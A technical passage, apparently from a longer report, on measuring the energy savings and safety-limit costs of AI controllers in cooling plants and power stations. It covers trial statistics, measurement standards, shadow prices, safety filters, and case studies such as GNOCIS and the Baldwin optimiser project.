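Luo and colleagues gave no uncertainty range for their savings. If their daily results varied as much as in the example above, the 95% range would be about 3.3 points either side, or roughly 6 to 12% at the university and 10 to 16% at the commercial building. That would be strong evidence that the AI saved energy at both sites, but weak evidence that it saved more at one than the other, because a 4-point difference could be due to chance.

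A comparison of advisory and autonomous modes can fail in the same way. Suppose the estimated saving in a short trial was 20% for advisory mode (95% range 5 to 35%) and 17% for autonomous mode (95% range 3 to 31%). Both modes would probably be saving something, but the manager couldn't tell which saved more.

With a randomised schedule, the analyst can test a result without assuming much about the plant. A computer redraws the schedule thousands of times by the same rules, relabels the recorded days to match each new schedule, and recalculates the difference between the modes. If only 1% of the redrawn schedules give a difference at least as large as the observed one, chance is an unlikely explanation.

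The manager also shouldn't stop the trial as soon as the result looks convincing. Checking five times at equal intervals, with a 5% test each time, raises the chance of a false alarm to about 14%. The Chicago study dealt with this by setting its stopping rules in advance and using a sequential test, which allows for repeated checks.

Ranges from before-and-after studies may be unreliable. Gondian and Thiery describe an earlier test on 537 commercial buildings, in which the best method's 95% ranges contained the true annual energy use only 71% of the time. They note that some buildings may have changed between the two periods, which would make the method look worse than it was. In their own test on thousands of simulations of French homes, a method that modelled the correlation between days gave reliable ranges. But real plants change between periods, and the ranges don't allow for that.

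### What the measurement standards require

A saving that determines a payment or appears in a public report may have to be measured under a recognised standard. The two main standards also use a baseline to measure savings, so a manager can compare modes by treating each one as a separate project with the same baseline.

The current edition of the IPMVP dates from 2022. EVO's *IPMVP Company Qualification Adherence with IPMVP* requires a complete measurement plan that names the edition and the method used. The protocol has four methods, called options. Options A and B measure the affected equipment, Option C uses the meters for the whole site, and Option D fills in missing data with a calibrated simulation. The *Core Concepts* draft also calls for:

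- **A full cycle.** The baseline should run from the site's highest energy use to its lowest, and the period after the change should cover at least one normal operating cycle. For most cooling plants that means a year, so a three-month trial falls short.
- **Adjustments.** Analysts correct for things that change routinely, such as weather, and separately for things that normally don't, such as the size of the building.
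- **Caution.** Where an estimate depends on judgement, it should not overstate the saving.

The protocol allows switching. In answer to a question about a heating algorithm that staff could easily turn on and off, EVO's *IPMVP Option* recommended Option B with adjacent on and off periods, as long as conditions such as the heating load stay constant. Nobody can hold the load constant in a working building, so the comparison has to use random assignment and adjustment to account for changes in load.

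Guideline 14, from the American engineering society ASHRAE, is more statistical. The current edition lists three approaches: measuring the affected equipment, measuring the whole building, and using a calibrated simulation. It also has an annex on calculating uncertainty (ASHRAE, 2023). A baseline model's total for the baseline period should be within 0.5% of the energy the building used, a limit that ASHRAE (2024) corrected from the 0.005% printed in 2023.

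Gondian and Thiery set out the guideline's approximate formula for uncertainty. For a plant with a daily standard deviation of 8%, ρ = 0.5 and a year of measurements after the change, the formula gives a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points. It comes from simple linear models, and Gondian and Thiery warn that analysts often apply it to other kinds of model without checking that it holds.

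The guideline is voluntary, and an addendum that changed its title and scope lists "major industrial process loads" among the exclusions (ASHRAE, 2025). The guideline covers an office building's chillers but may not cover a chemical plant's main process.

Under either standard, a useful check is that a saving should be at least twice its standard error (NSW Government, *Measurement and Verification Guide Module 2*, 2023). With 45 days in each mode and a standard deviation of 8 points, the standard error is 1.7 points, so the 9% and 13% savings would pass easily, but a 2-point gap between modes would fail.

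A measured saving does not guarantee the same saving in future, whichever standard is used. The *Core Concepts* draft limits a verified saving to the period in which it was measured, and a report that assumes the same saving in later years no longer follows the protocol. If the manager's trial finds that autonomous mode saves 12%, using that figure for next year is still a forecast, and it holds only while the AI, its limits and the plant stay much the same.

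## Estimating what each safety limit costs

A trial like the manager's measures the performance lost to all the narrow limits together, so it doesn't show which limit to loosen first. Testing every limit separately would take far too long. The cooling controller of Luo and colleagues, for example, had 59 limits on actions and 24 on observed conditions. To help estimate each limit's effect, the manager can log the best action that each limit ruled out, rerun past decisions in a simulator, calculate the gain from loosening a limit slightly (its shadow price), or loosen limits in stages on the real plant.

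All four start from the same constrained optimisation problem. In each cycle, the controller looks for the action *a* with the lowest energy use *E*(*a*) that respects every limit:

minimise *E*(*a*) subject to *g*ᵢ(*a*) ≤ *b*ᵢ for every limit *i*.

Here *g*ᵢ(*a*) is the quantity being limited, such as the highest supply water temperature over the next 15 minutes, and *b*ᵢ is the highest value allowed, such as 45°F. The cost of a limit is the energy the plant would save if *b*ᵢ were higher.

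### How the cooling controller applied its limits

The software of Luo and colleagues applied its action limits while it was still generating candidates, so it never forecast the energy use of an action that broke one of them. It checked the condition limits afterwards, with the margin for uncertainty described earlier. In symbols, it removed any candidate for which

*μ* + *ασ* > *u*,

where *μ* is the networks' average forecast, *σ* is their standard deviation, *u* is the limit, and the multiplier *α* sets how cautious the software is.

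Suppose the forecast water temperature is 44.6°F, the uncertainty is 0.3°F and the multiplier is 2. The sum is 44.6 + 2 × 0.3 = 45.2°F, so the candidate fails a 45°F limit even though the forecast is below it. With the multiplier of 1 that Luo and colleagues used, the sum would be 44.9°F and the candidate would pass. For this candidate, raising the multiplier from 1 to 2 has the same effect as lowering the limit by 0.3°F. An engineer could therefore tighten every condition limit at once by raising the multiplier, which doesn't appear in the list of limits.

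Some limits also changed over time. One temperature limit depended on six other values, some measured at the plant and some chosen by the facility manager. A record of how much a limit reduced performance should therefore include the limit's value at the time.

### Logging the actions that limits reject

Here is one invented decision at the first constructed plant, with a 45°F limit and a multiplier of 2:

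| Candidate | Forecast energy over 15 minutes | Forecast temperature | Uncertainty | Temperature plus margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 285 kWh | 44.2°F | 0.2°F | 44.6°F | Permitted |
| B | 282 kWh | 44.6°F | 0.3°F | 45.2°F | Rejected |
| C | 279 kWh | 45.3°F | 0.2°F | 45.7°F | Rejected |

The AI picks A, and the log records that C would have used 6 kWh less. Half of that difference comes from the safety margin, because B's forecast is below 45°F, and the other half comes from the limit itself. A model with less uncertain forecasts could save the first 3 kWh without anyone raising the limit.

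The AI decides every five minutes but forecasts 15 minutes ahead, so simply adding up these differences would count each saving about three times. A difference of 6 kWh over 15 minutes is 2 kWh for each five-minute cycle. If every cycle looked like this one, the limit would reduce savings by 576 kWh a day, or about 17 MWh a month.

For condition limits, keeping the log takes almost no extra computing because the software has already scored the rejected candidates. For action limits, the software has to run a second search with one limit removed. That search can run overnight, whereas Luo and colleagues' live controller had to produce each decision within a minute.

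The log should also show whether a candidate broke any other limits. If C also needed a pump speed that another limit forbids, raising the temperature limit alone would not have made C available. The estimate for a single limit should therefore use the best candidate that only that limit ruled out.

The method is unreliable when the forecasts are wrong. It tends to overestimate the loss because it selects the rejected actions with the lowest forecast energy use, and the plant never tries those actions to test the forecasts. It also treats each decision separately. If the AI had let the water warm up at 2:00, the plant would have been in a different state at 2:05 and might have needed more cooling later. The log is therefore better for ranking limits than for estimating how much energy the plant would save without them.

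### Finding limits that are too tight

Luo and colleagues saw two signs that their AI was over-constrained. Sometimes conflicting limits left it with no permitted action, and sometimes its limits forbade actions that the old rule-based controller had taken. They found the second problem by regularly comparing the two controllers' decisions.

Both discoveries can become automatic checks. Whenever no candidate remains, the software can repeat the search with each limit removed in turn and record which removals leave at least one permitted action. If no single removal works, it can try pairs. Suppose one limit requires at least two pumps to run, and another caps the water pressure at a level that two pumps always exceed. Removing either limit would fix this, so the check would list both, and the engineers would decide which is wrong.

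The list can be empty even when every limit is right. On a very hot day the plant may be unable to meet all its legitimate limits, and in unfamiliar conditions the networks' predictions may differ so much that the uncertainty margin rules out every candidate. The record should include the weather and whether any candidate would have passed with the margin's multiplier set to zero.

For the second check, the old rules keep calculating their settings in the background while the AI runs the plant. The software tests those settings against the AI's limits and counts how often each limit forbids them. It also records whether the AI's model rates the forbidden settings as better than the AI's own choice. A limit should be near the top of the engineers' list if it often blocks settings that the plant used for years without trouble and that the AI would also choose if allowed. Years of use are good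 evidence that a setting is safe in ordinary conditions, but weak evidence about rare failures.

As another sign, Luo and colleagues mention that some condition limits were so tight that both the AI and the old rules violated them. Engineers can look for such violations in records from before the AI was introduced. None of these checks will find a needless limit that the old rules also happened to meet.

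### Rerunning decisions in a simulator

A simulator can model the plant for a whole month, so it includes the later effects that the log leaves out. Engineers replay the month's weather and cooling load twice, once with every limit in place and once with one limit loosened, and subtract the results. Because both runs are simulated, some of the simulator's errors cancel out.

Yu, Hui and colleagues (2021), in *District Cooling System Control for Providing Operating Reserve*, varied a limit in this way. They simulated a system in Hengqin, China, that sends chilled water to 12 buildings, and trained an AI to reduce the system's power use for 15 minutes when the grid needs lower demand. The AI had to keep power use below 60 MW in the main test, and they also tried caps from 30 to 80 MW. Lower caps left the buildings warmer, and the AI couldn't meet caps below 45 MW because the water flow had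 a physical minimum. Testing only the 60 MW cap would not have revealed that threshold.

Good simulators are hard to get. Luo and colleagues had no simulator accurate enough for their plants, and they note that the effort of building a physics-based model can be hard to justify for an older building. Su and colleagues warn that a controller may satisfy its limits in simulation and still break them on the real system. The risk is greatest in conditions that a limit has kept the plant out of, because engineers have no data from them to check the simulator against. One reasonable test is to use the simulator to predict the effect of a limit that engineers have already relaxed, and compare the prediction with what happened.

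The estimate also depends on the controller's training. An AI that learned within narrow limits may make poor use of wider ones until it retrains, so the engineers should run the simulation both with and without retraining.

### Reading the shadow price

The shadow price of a limit is the rate at which the best achievable result improves as the limit loosens. Suppose a plant's daily energy use depends only on its chilled water setpoint *T*:

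*E*(*T*) = 9,000 + 20 × (48 − *T*)² kWh.

The plant would use least energy at 48°F, because warmer water would make the pumps and fans work too hard. But a limit requires *T* ≤ *b*, with *b* = 45. For any limit below 48°F, the best setpoint is the limit itself, so the lowest possible energy use is

*V*(*b*) = 9,000 + 20 × (48 − *b*)².

Its slope is −40 × (48 − *b*), which is −120 at *b* = 45°F. The shadow price, λ, is this slope with the sign reversed, or 120 kWh a day per degree. At $100 per MWh, that is $12 a day per degree.

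Optimisation software can find λ without solving the problem again for a different limit. It adds λ × (*T* − *b*) to the energy use and finds the point where the total stops changing as *T* changes. At that point, −40 × (48 − *T*) + λ = 0, so λ = 120 at 45°F. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, derives the same result for problems with many variables and limits. If a limit doesn't affect the best action, its λ is zero.

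The price applies only to small changes:

| New limit | Change predicted from the price | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| 44°F | 120 kWh more | 140 kWh more |
| 45.1°F | 12 kWh less | 11.8 kWh less |
| 46°F | 120 kWh less | 100 kWh less |
| 48°F | 360 kWh less | 180 kWh less |
| 50°F | 600 kWh less | 180 kWh less |

Here the price exaggerates the gain from loosening the limit and understates the loss from tightening it. The same is true in linear problems, where energy use and limits are all straight-line functions of the settings, if the change is large enough to alter the price. In these problems, *V* consists of connected straight segments that get flatter as the limit loosens, as *Analyzing changes in optimal variables in linear programming with uncertain parameters* (2026) illustrates with a small electricity grid. The price is constant along each segment and drops at the next corner.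 *Sensitivity Analysis*, part of the manual for the optimisation program MOSEK, describes how to calculate the range over which a price holds, but cautions that the standard method can mislead.

Shadow prices are much less useful when choices must be whole numbers. *Sensitivity Analysis*, from the software maker AIMMS, doesn't use them at all for such problems. A cooling plant can't run 1.3 chillers, so loosening a limit may save nothing until the plant can turn one off, and then save a lot.

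Luo and colleagues' controller searches through a list of candidates, so it doesn't produce shadow prices. Engineers could estimate one by repeating the search with a slightly higher limit, but the increase must be large enough to admit new candidates. If the setpoint moves in steps of half a degree, raising its cap by a tenth of a degree would give an estimate of zero.

Some learning controllers do produce these numbers. In Lagrangian methods, the AI learns a multiplier for each limit during training, which sets the penalty for breaking that limit. *CLAUSE* (2025), on AI agents that answer questions from a network of facts, interprets the multiplier on a budget as the accuracy gained from one more unit, such as an extra token of text. That interpretation holds only if training has found the best policy. In *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants*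 (2024), the multipliers kept growing during training, and *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) describes multipliers that swung up and down throughout. A multiplier read at a single point in training could therefore be far from the limit's true effect on performance.

*Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), on self-driving cars, treats a multiplier above a set threshold as a sign that no action can satisfy the limit. An empty list of candidates means the same thing. Su and colleagues point out that Lagrangian methods encourage an AI to respect its limits but can't ensure that it does, so a deployer who chooses one for its multipliers gives up that guarantee.

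### Why the costs of single limits don't add up

In the first constructed plant, moving from wide to narrow limits raised the plant's energy use under the AI from 740 to 820 MWh a month. Suppose only three limits changed: a cap on the chiller setpoint, a cap on the supply water temperature, and a minimum number of chillers running. The two temperature caps forbid the same actions. Warmer water also lets each chiller do more cooling, so the plant can run fewer chillers if the minimum allows it.

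| Limits loosened | Monthly energy | Saved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 820 MWh | 0 |
| Setpoint cap only | 820 MWh | 0 |
| Supply temperature cap only | 820 MWh | 0 |
| Minimum chillers only | 800 MWh | 20 MWh |
| Both temperature caps | 775 MWh | 45 MWh |
| All three | 740 MWh | 80 MWh |

Loosening the limits one at a time gives an estimate of 20 MWh for the total energy use they add, a quarter of the real figure. Starting from the wide limits and tightening one at a time gives 155 MWh, nearly twice the real figure. Each of the two temperature caps adds 60 MWh because it blocks the warmer water, and the chiller limit adds 35 MWh.

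Shadow prices have the same problem with duplicates. If two limits both hold the setpoint at 45°F in the earlier example, only the sum of their prices is fixed, at 120. Software might report 120 and 0, or 60 and 60, and Lee gives a similar example with infinitely many valid answers. *Optimal robust comonotonic risk sharing under operational constraints* (2026), on sharing insurance-style risks, proves that when a limit in a linear problem has several valid prices, the gain from loosening it is the smallest of them and the loss from tightening it is the largest. By the same rule, loosening one of the two limits here gains nothing, while tightening it raises energy use by 120 kWh a day for each degree.

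The practical approach is to estimate one cost for each group of limits that often reject the same candidates. The manager can identify these groups from the rejected-action log, then report one cost for the two temperature caps and another for all three limits, without dividing the total among the individual limits.

### Loosening limits in stages

Loosening a limit in stages is the only method that measures its effect on the real plant. For example, owners who want to raise the supply water limit from 45 to 47°F could do it in half-degree steps, with the AI using the old limit on some days and the new one on others, chosen at random. Before each step, the safety engineers would decide which events would end it, such as rooms becoming too humid or the water staying above the new limit for more than ten minutes.

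A single step will usually save too little energy to measure. By the formula in the previous section, a plant whose daily energy use varies by 8% would need about 1,000 days under each setting to detect a difference of 1 percentage point. Detecting the 8-point difference between wide and narrow limits would take only about 16 days under each. The intermediate steps show whether the plant stays safe, and the manager can compare energy use between just the first and last settings.

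Loosening limits in stages can give misleading results when the limits interact. If the engineers in the three-limit example raised the setpoint cap first, they would see no saving and might conclude that loosening the limits was pointless. The AI's model also has little data on newly permitted settings, so early results may understate the eventual gain. Both problems are reasons to use the log or a simulator first to choose which limits to loosen together.

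### Deciding which limits to keep

A cost estimate doesn't measure the harm a limit prevents. A limit with an estimated cost of zero may matter only once in ten years, and a costly limit may prevent enough harm to justify the energy cost. For each costly limit, the manager should ask the engineers what harm it prevents and how they chose its value. If they can name a harm and the value follows from it, the limit should stay unless the owners accept more risk.

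Some limits are wrong because of a basic error. Luo and colleagues found sensors that reported in different units from the limits. Other limits are out of date. Power lines can safely carry more electricity in cold weather, but according to Potomac Economics' *IMM Quarterly Report Fall 2025* (2026), some owners of lines in the northern part of MISO, a large US power grid, keep their summer limits until as late as 1 December. One such limit generated $63 million in congestion costs from the start of October until its owner raised it. Potomac Economics, which monitors the grid's market, estimated that raising it earlier would have avoided nearly all of this. Congestion costs are usually calculated by multiplying a line's shadow price by the power flowing through it, so the saving in generating costs may have been much smaller. Still, the outdated limit was expensive, and raising it earlier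 would not have required anyone to accept more risk.

When two limits guard against the same harm, the engineers can usually keep the more direct one and remove the other. For example, a cap on supply water temperature protects the building more directly than a cap on the chiller's setpoint. But some duplicate limits are deliberate backups. If the supply water sensor fails, the setpoint cap may be the only protection left, so the engineers might loosen it to 49°F instead of removing it.

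### The cost of fallback and override time

Limits also reduce the energy saving when they switch the AI off. Suppose the AI in the constructed plant saves 20% while it is in control, and is in control 90% of the time. Its saving over the whole month is then 18%, so the hours on the fixed rules reduce the saving by 2 percentage points.

Those hours may depend more on the restart procedure than on the limits, especially if someone has to turn the AI back on by hand, as Trane sometimes did. Ten percent of a 30-day month is 72 hours. If that came from 12 shutdowns, and the original problem lasted 20 minutes each time, the problems lasted 4 hours in total and the AI stayed off for the other 68 until it was restarted. Looser limits might prevent some shutdowns, but a faster review would recover most of the lost time without changing any limit.

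For each shutdown, the log should record the cause, when the problem ended and when the AI resumed. Luo and colleagues list several causes other than exceeding a safety limit, including software bugs and people who were uncomfortable with the AI's choices. The manager should estimate the lost saving from what the AI saved in other hours with similar weather and load. If most shutdowns happen on hot days, when the AI saves less, using the average saving of 20% would overstate the loss.

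Partial overrides, in which the building management system changes an action but leaves the AI on, are easier to miss. Detecting them requires logging both the action the AI requested and the one the plant carried out.

### Safety filters with and without limits

Many recent studies of partial overrides concern safety filters. According to *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026), most existing filters leave an action alone until it crosses a safety threshold, then override it completely.

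Yu and colleagues added such a filter to their simulated cooling system. It reduced the water flow whenever the AI's choice would have pushed power use above the cap. They compared the result with an AI that had no filter but paid a penalty for missing the cap:

| | With filter | Without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Average temperature deviation | 0.85°C | 0.80°C |
| Largest deviation in any building | 0.93°C | 1.18°C |
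| Buildings outside the comfort range | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |

With the filter, the average deviation was slightly larger, but the discomfort was spread more evenly. The filter also kept power below the cap throughout training, while the other AI sometimes exceeded the cap by more than 40 MW. The better training score with the filter, −30 against −45, doesn't show that it served the buildings' temperatures better, as Yu and colleagues conclude, because the other AI's score included the penalty for missing the cap.

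Oh and colleagues tested filters on simulated cars. In a task where the car had to reach a goal without hitting pillars or walls, cars trained with a filter ended up performing at least as well as cars without one. One of the two filters allowed no collisions during training. The other, which relied on a neural network's estimate of whether the car was safe, allowed some collisions, but fewer than occurred without a filter.

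Both studies compare a strictly enforced limit with a loosely enforced one, so neither measures how much the limit itself reduces performance. Even without a filter, the cooling AI was penalized for exceeding the cap, and the car's run ended when it crashed, so it lost any further reward. The comparison is still useful to an engineer choosing a filter.

*From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) comes closer, because it tested real robots with the filter on and off. They completed about 80% of their tasks either way. The filter slowed a robot down when a person came near but kept it on its planned path. In a sorting task, the success rate with this filter was 37% higher than with a control barrier function, a common alternative that can push a robot off its path. So two filters that guard against the same harm can reduce performance by very different amounts. Success rates also don't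 measure delay, which is the most likely way for a filter that slows the robot to reduce performance.

According to *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026), such losses can occur when a filter pushes a robot into situations that were rare in its training, where it performs badly even after the filter stops intervening. Slowing the robot down avoids this but doesn't help when something blocks its path, so the paper proposes training robots on several ways to complete each task. A log of rejected actions wouldn't show this loss, because the poor performance comes after the override.

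Counting interventions isn't enough either. Oh and colleagues note that an AI that doesn't know about its filter may keep repeating the same unsafe request. This inflates the count. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) describes a filter that accounts for how much it will have to intervene later. In 100 simulated collision-avoidance tests, it cut average intervention effort by about half compared with a conventional filter. Effort measures how much the filter changed the AI's actions, but a large change may not affect the task, while a small one may ruin it. At a cooling plant, the manager would still have to compare energy use under each filter with the limits held fixed.

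## Evidence from power stations and process plants

Power stations and refineries used optimisers in both modes long before Google tried one on its cooling, so the manager might look there for a measured mode gap or constraint cost. The most detailed case is a coal-fired power station in Illinois that achieved less than half of its fuel-efficiency target. The project's data don't support treating this shortfall as a constraint cost, although the vendor blamed it mainly on the priority the plant gave to stability and emissions.

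### GNOCIS at two power stations

A coal-fired boiler has dozens of settings that affect how the fuel burns, including how much air reaches each burner. Settings that burn the coal more completely can also produce more of the pollutants called nitrogen oxides (NOx). GNOCIS, the 1990s optimiser, continuously searched for the best balance between complete combustion and low NOx.

Menzies and colleagues tested the software at Gaston Unit 4, a 270-megawatt (MW) unit in Alabama. They trained its models on three or four months of records from about 100 measurements. They also ran the boiler at unusual settings for short periods so that the training data would include conditions outside the boiler's normal range. At first the software only showed its recommendations to the operators. Later, the engineers let it apply them directly.

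Under direct control, boiler efficiency rose by nearly 0.4 percentage points, from about 88.1% to 88.5%. Boiler efficiency is the share of the fuel's heat that ends up in the steam, so the boiler needed about 0.45% less coal to make the same amount of steam. These early results come from an unfinished test and cover only hours when the unit was generating 250 to 270 MW.

The software couldn't adjust excess oxygen during that test. Boilers take in more air than combustion requires, because too little air leaves fuel unburned, but the surplus carries heat up the chimney. Reducing the surplus is a standard way to improve efficiency, so the software might have improved efficiency more if it had controlled the oxygen too. Measuring any loss from this restriction would take a matching closed-loop test with oxygen included.

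Two earlier papers, *GNOCIS an update of the generic NOx control intelligent system* and *Progress report on the development and demonstration of the Generic NOx Control*, covered prototype tests at Gaston and at Kingsnorth, a 500 MW unit in England. But the difference between an earlier advisory result and the closed-loop result wouldn't measure the mode gap, because more than the mode had changed. The engineers generally added the results of each round of tests to the training data for later models, so the closed-loop version had more training data. The project as a whole aimed to cut NOx by 10 to 35% without making anything else worse, whereas the closed-loop test aimed for maximum efficiency. And if the earlier advice covered excess oxygen, the advisory version had an extra setting to work with.

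At Kingsnorth the software could adjust only seven settings to reduce the unburned carbon in the ash while keeping NOx below 390 parts per million. To check its advice, Menzies and colleagues picked four periods of operation, asked two experts what the operators should have been told, and compared their answers with the software's. This is a sensible check before anyone acts on the advice, but it measures agreement with experts rather than savings. A setting better than any the experts knew of would have counted as a mistake.

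### The heat-rate result at Baldwin

James, McDermott and colleagues (2008) wrote *Demonstration of Integrated Optimization Software at the Baldwin Energy Complex* for NeuCo, which sold the software. The report describes a project that ran from 2004 to 2007 at a plant with three coal-fired units of nearly 600 MW each. The US Department of Energy paid 45% of the project's budget of about $19 million.

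NeuCo developed five products. Three mainly adjusted equipment directly. One controlled the mix of fuel and air, another coordinated the furnace with the system that uses ammonia to remove NOx from the exhaust, and the third timed the cleaning of soot from surfaces inside the boiler. The other two advised people on efficiency and maintenance.

The main measure of efficiency was heat rate, the fuel energy a station uses to generate one kilowatt-hour of electricity. American engineers measure it in British thermal units (Btu), and a lower figure is better. One kilowatt-hour equals 3,412 Btu, so a station with a heat rate of 10,000 turns about 34% of its fuel's energy into electricity. NeuCo's target improvement of 1.5% would lower that station's heat rate to 9,850, while the reported improvement of 0.67% would lower it to 9,933.

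The 0.67% is an average across the three units after a statistical adjustment. The raw measurements, from hours when each unit was generating more than 600 MW, look rather different:

| | Before (Btu/kWh) | With the optimisers (Btu/kWh) | Measured change | Adjusted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 9,931 | 9,882 | 0.50% better | 0.80% better |
| Unit 2 | 10,171 | 10,090 | 0.80% better | 0.91% better |
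| Unit 3 | 10,021 | 10,053 | 0.32% worse | 0.30% better |
| Average | | | 0.33% better | 0.67% better |

Including hours above 550 MW gives a measured average of 0.31% and an adjusted one of 0.70%.

Heat rate depends on the weather and on how well the plant's condenser is working, so James and colleagues had to adjust for these. They trained one neural network on data from before the optimisers were in regular use, and another on 2007 data with the optimisers on. They then gave both networks the same 2007 conditions (the unit's output, air temperature and humidity, and condenser pressure) and took the difference between their predictions as the effect of the software.

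The adjustment doubled the average improvement, and about 60% of the increase came from Unit 3, where it turned a loss into a gain. The Unit 3 result looks unreliable. The second network was trained on 2007 data, so its average prediction for 2007 should be close to the measured average. For Unit 1 the two differ by less than 1 Btu/kWh. For Unit 3 the network's average is 10,116 Btu/kWh, 64 above the measured figure, and that gap is about twice the 31 Btu/kWh improvement that the adjustment found. The two averages may cover slightly different hours, which could explain some of the gap, but the analysis still can't establish whether Unit 3 got better or worse. The evidence for Units 1 and 2 is stronger because both the measured and adjusted figures show an improvement.

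### Did stability and emissions cause the shortfall?

James and colleagues wrote that the project missed the 1.5% target largely because the plant prioritized stable combustion and low NOx over heat rate. They argued that the same software could have reached the target with different priorities.

Units 1 and 2 burn coal in cyclones, chambers hot enough to melt the ash so that it runs out as slag. If the slag hardens, staff may have to shut the unit down and clear the cyclone with dynamite. The optimiser therefore tried to keep a signal from the flame sensors, the best available clue to the temperature, above 65%. Staff also wanted to keep the plant's average NOx emissions over 30 days well below a legal cap, because the penalty for exceeding it was severe.

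Nobody tested what would have happened if heat rate had been the top priority. James and colleagues instead drew a curve of possible combinations of NOx and heat-rate improvements, and assumed that the plant could reach any point on it by changing its priorities. The curve doesn't specify how much heat rate would improve for a given sacrifice in NOx reduction, so it can't show that giving up some of that reduction would have been enough to reach a 1.5% heat-rate improvement.

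Some of the data do point to a real trade-off between NOx and heat rate. On Unit 3, a model trained on hours when only the combustion software was running predicted lower NOx but a higher heat rate than a model trained on hours with no optimiser. Adding the soot-cleaning software brought the heat rate back down. The two cyclone units also fit the pattern when hours above 550 MW are included. In the adjusted figures, Unit 2's heat rate improved by 1.21% with almost no change in NOx emissions or ammonia use, while Unit 1's improved by only 0.66% with large cuts in both. The comparison is loose, because the plant's staff had long since stopped expecting these two apparently identical units to behave alike. Unit 2 also missed the target, even though it had almost no NOx reduction to trade against heat rate.

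Cyclone stability can't explain the result at Unit 3, which has no cyclones and did worst of the three.

The NOx reduction was also smaller than reported. James and colleagues put the average cut in furnace NOx at 12 to 14%, far above the 5% target, and the plant was supposed to have accepted a worse heat rate in exchange for this surplus. For hours above 600 MW, they calculated the cut by adding the 6.2% fall in NOx at the chimney to the 7.9% fall in ammonia use. But these are percentages of different quantities. The furnace's NOx is the amount leaving the chimney plus the amount removed by the ammonia, so if ammonia removes NOx in proportion to the amount used, the percentage fall in the total must lie between the other two at each unit. Calculating it this way for each unit gives an average cut of about 6 to 9%. That still beats the target, but it leaves less surplus NOx reduction to give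 up for a better heat rate.

A simpler explanation is that the target was too ambitious. EPRI's *Power Plant Optimization Industry Experience* (2005), a survey by an electricity industry research institute, found that optimisers had improved heat rate by up to 1 percentage point in units that run near full output most of the time, as Baldwin's do. Elsewhere, the survey gives an upper end of only 0.5% at full load. EPRI called these figures approximate because heat rate is hard to measure while a plant is running, but a 1.5% improvement would have been exceptional compared with either figure.

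Even if the vendor is right, the missing 0.8 points weren't lost to a constraint, because putting heat rate ahead of NOx would have changed the software's goal rather than its limits. Engineers could have measured the performance lost to limits Baldwin did have, such as the 65% minimum for the flame signal and the margin below the NOx cap.

### Fuel, timing and disabled controls

Declining coal quality may have hidden part of the improvement. The average energy content of Baldwin's coal fell between 2004 and 2007, which would tend to worsen the heat rate, and the adjustment didn't allow for it. James and colleagues couldn't say how large this effect was. The bigger change of fuel, from Illinois coal to low-sulphur coal from the Powder River Basin, doesn't affect the comparison because the plant completed it in 2002. James and colleagues nevertheless credited the software with helping the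 plant make that switch, two years before the project began.

James and colleagues compared the year to April 2006 with the year to February 2008, using only hours with the optimisers off from the first year and only hours with them on from the second. This choice of hours adds to the usual weaknesses of a before-and-after comparison. The software was already installed on Units 1 and 2 in the first year, and most of its early problems with the cyclones occurred in 2005. Some of the "off" hours may therefore be times when operators had turned the software off because the boilers were running badly. If so, the comparison overstates the benefit of the optimisers.

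It also means that the 0.67% applies only to time in control, like the followed-hours figure from an advisory trial. James and colleagues charted when each optimiser was on, and the share of time they were on rose during the project, but the paper did not report the overall share. If the software had been in control for 80% of the hours and made no difference in the rest, the improvement over all hours would have been about 0.54%.

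The operators also limited what the software could do while it was on. NeuCo had connected it to more than 50 settings on Units 1 and 2 and more than 25 on Unit 3. Operators could enable or disable each setting, and many stayed disabled. The plant had asked NeuCo to concentrate on the problems it most wanted solved, to reduce the risk to three valuable units, and James and colleagues acknowledged that "many strong levers have yet to be employed". Restricting the settings is much closer to a safety limit than ranking the goals is. It may explain part of the shortfall, but James and colleagues didn't compare the heat rate with more and fewer settings enabled.

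Finally, the result doesn't isolate the effect of direct control, because people were also acting on the software's advice during the same period. James and colleagues listed 492 instances of advice in 2007. In one case, the software detected that a fan was drawing more current than usual, and engineers traced the problem to a large hole in an air duct. In another, a faulty temperature sensor had stopped the automatic soot cleaning, and the operators had overlooked the alarm. The software flagged that part of the boiler had hardly been cleaned for eight hours, and staff cleaned it before the build-up could force a cut in output.

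Advice like this could be worth a lot, but its value is hard to measure because nobody knows when the staff would have found the problem themselves. NeuCo's estimate of the financial benefits included $1.3 to $1.4 million per unit each year from a 0.75% increase in the time the plant was available to generate, but that increase was a judgement rather than a measurement.

### Why engineers distrust advisory optimisers

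As Baldwin shows, a disappointing autonomous result reveals little about the effect of limits. Many process engineers would expect advisory mode to do worse than autonomous mode anyway. In Control Global's *Smart manufacturing for excellence in process plants*, the engineer Umesh Mathur says that advisory applications "hardly ever provide sustained economic benefits". If he is right, a forecast of autonomous performance based on a good advisory trial could be too low, at least over several years.

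Mathur was talking about real-time optimisation, which refineries and chemical plants have used for more than 35 years. The software contains a model of the plant's physics and chemistry, which can have a million equations for a large plant. It waits until the plant is running steadily, then recalibrates the model against the latest measurements. It reads the current prices of feedstocks, products and energy, along with the limits that operators or engineers have set. It then searches for the most profitable settings within those limits.

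In a closed-loop system, the software sends these settings to a lower layer of controllers, which move the plant towards them minute by minute. According to Mathur, such systems typically take from under a month to two years to pay for themselves, and run at least 99% of the time. He gives no data for advisory systems.

Mathur's claim also covers more than who approves each action. He calls a system advisory if it isn't connected to that lower layer of controllers, so the operator has to approve the new settings and also move the plant to them, often while the best settings are changing. His comparison doesn't cover an arrangement in which the operator approves the settings and the controllers apply them.

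Real-time optimisation could in principle isolate the execution effect. If the software reads the same limits from the control system in advisory and autonomous modes, the constraint cost is zero and the whole mode gap comes from the execution effect. A refinery could measure that gap by comparing its profit on advisory and autonomous days, after correcting for prices and feedstock.

No industrial AI deployment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have reported savings in both advisory and control modes against the same baseline, let alone under the same safety limits. One likely reason is that plants treat advisory mode as a stage of commissioning and have little reason to return to it once the software is in control.

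### How long optimisers stay in use

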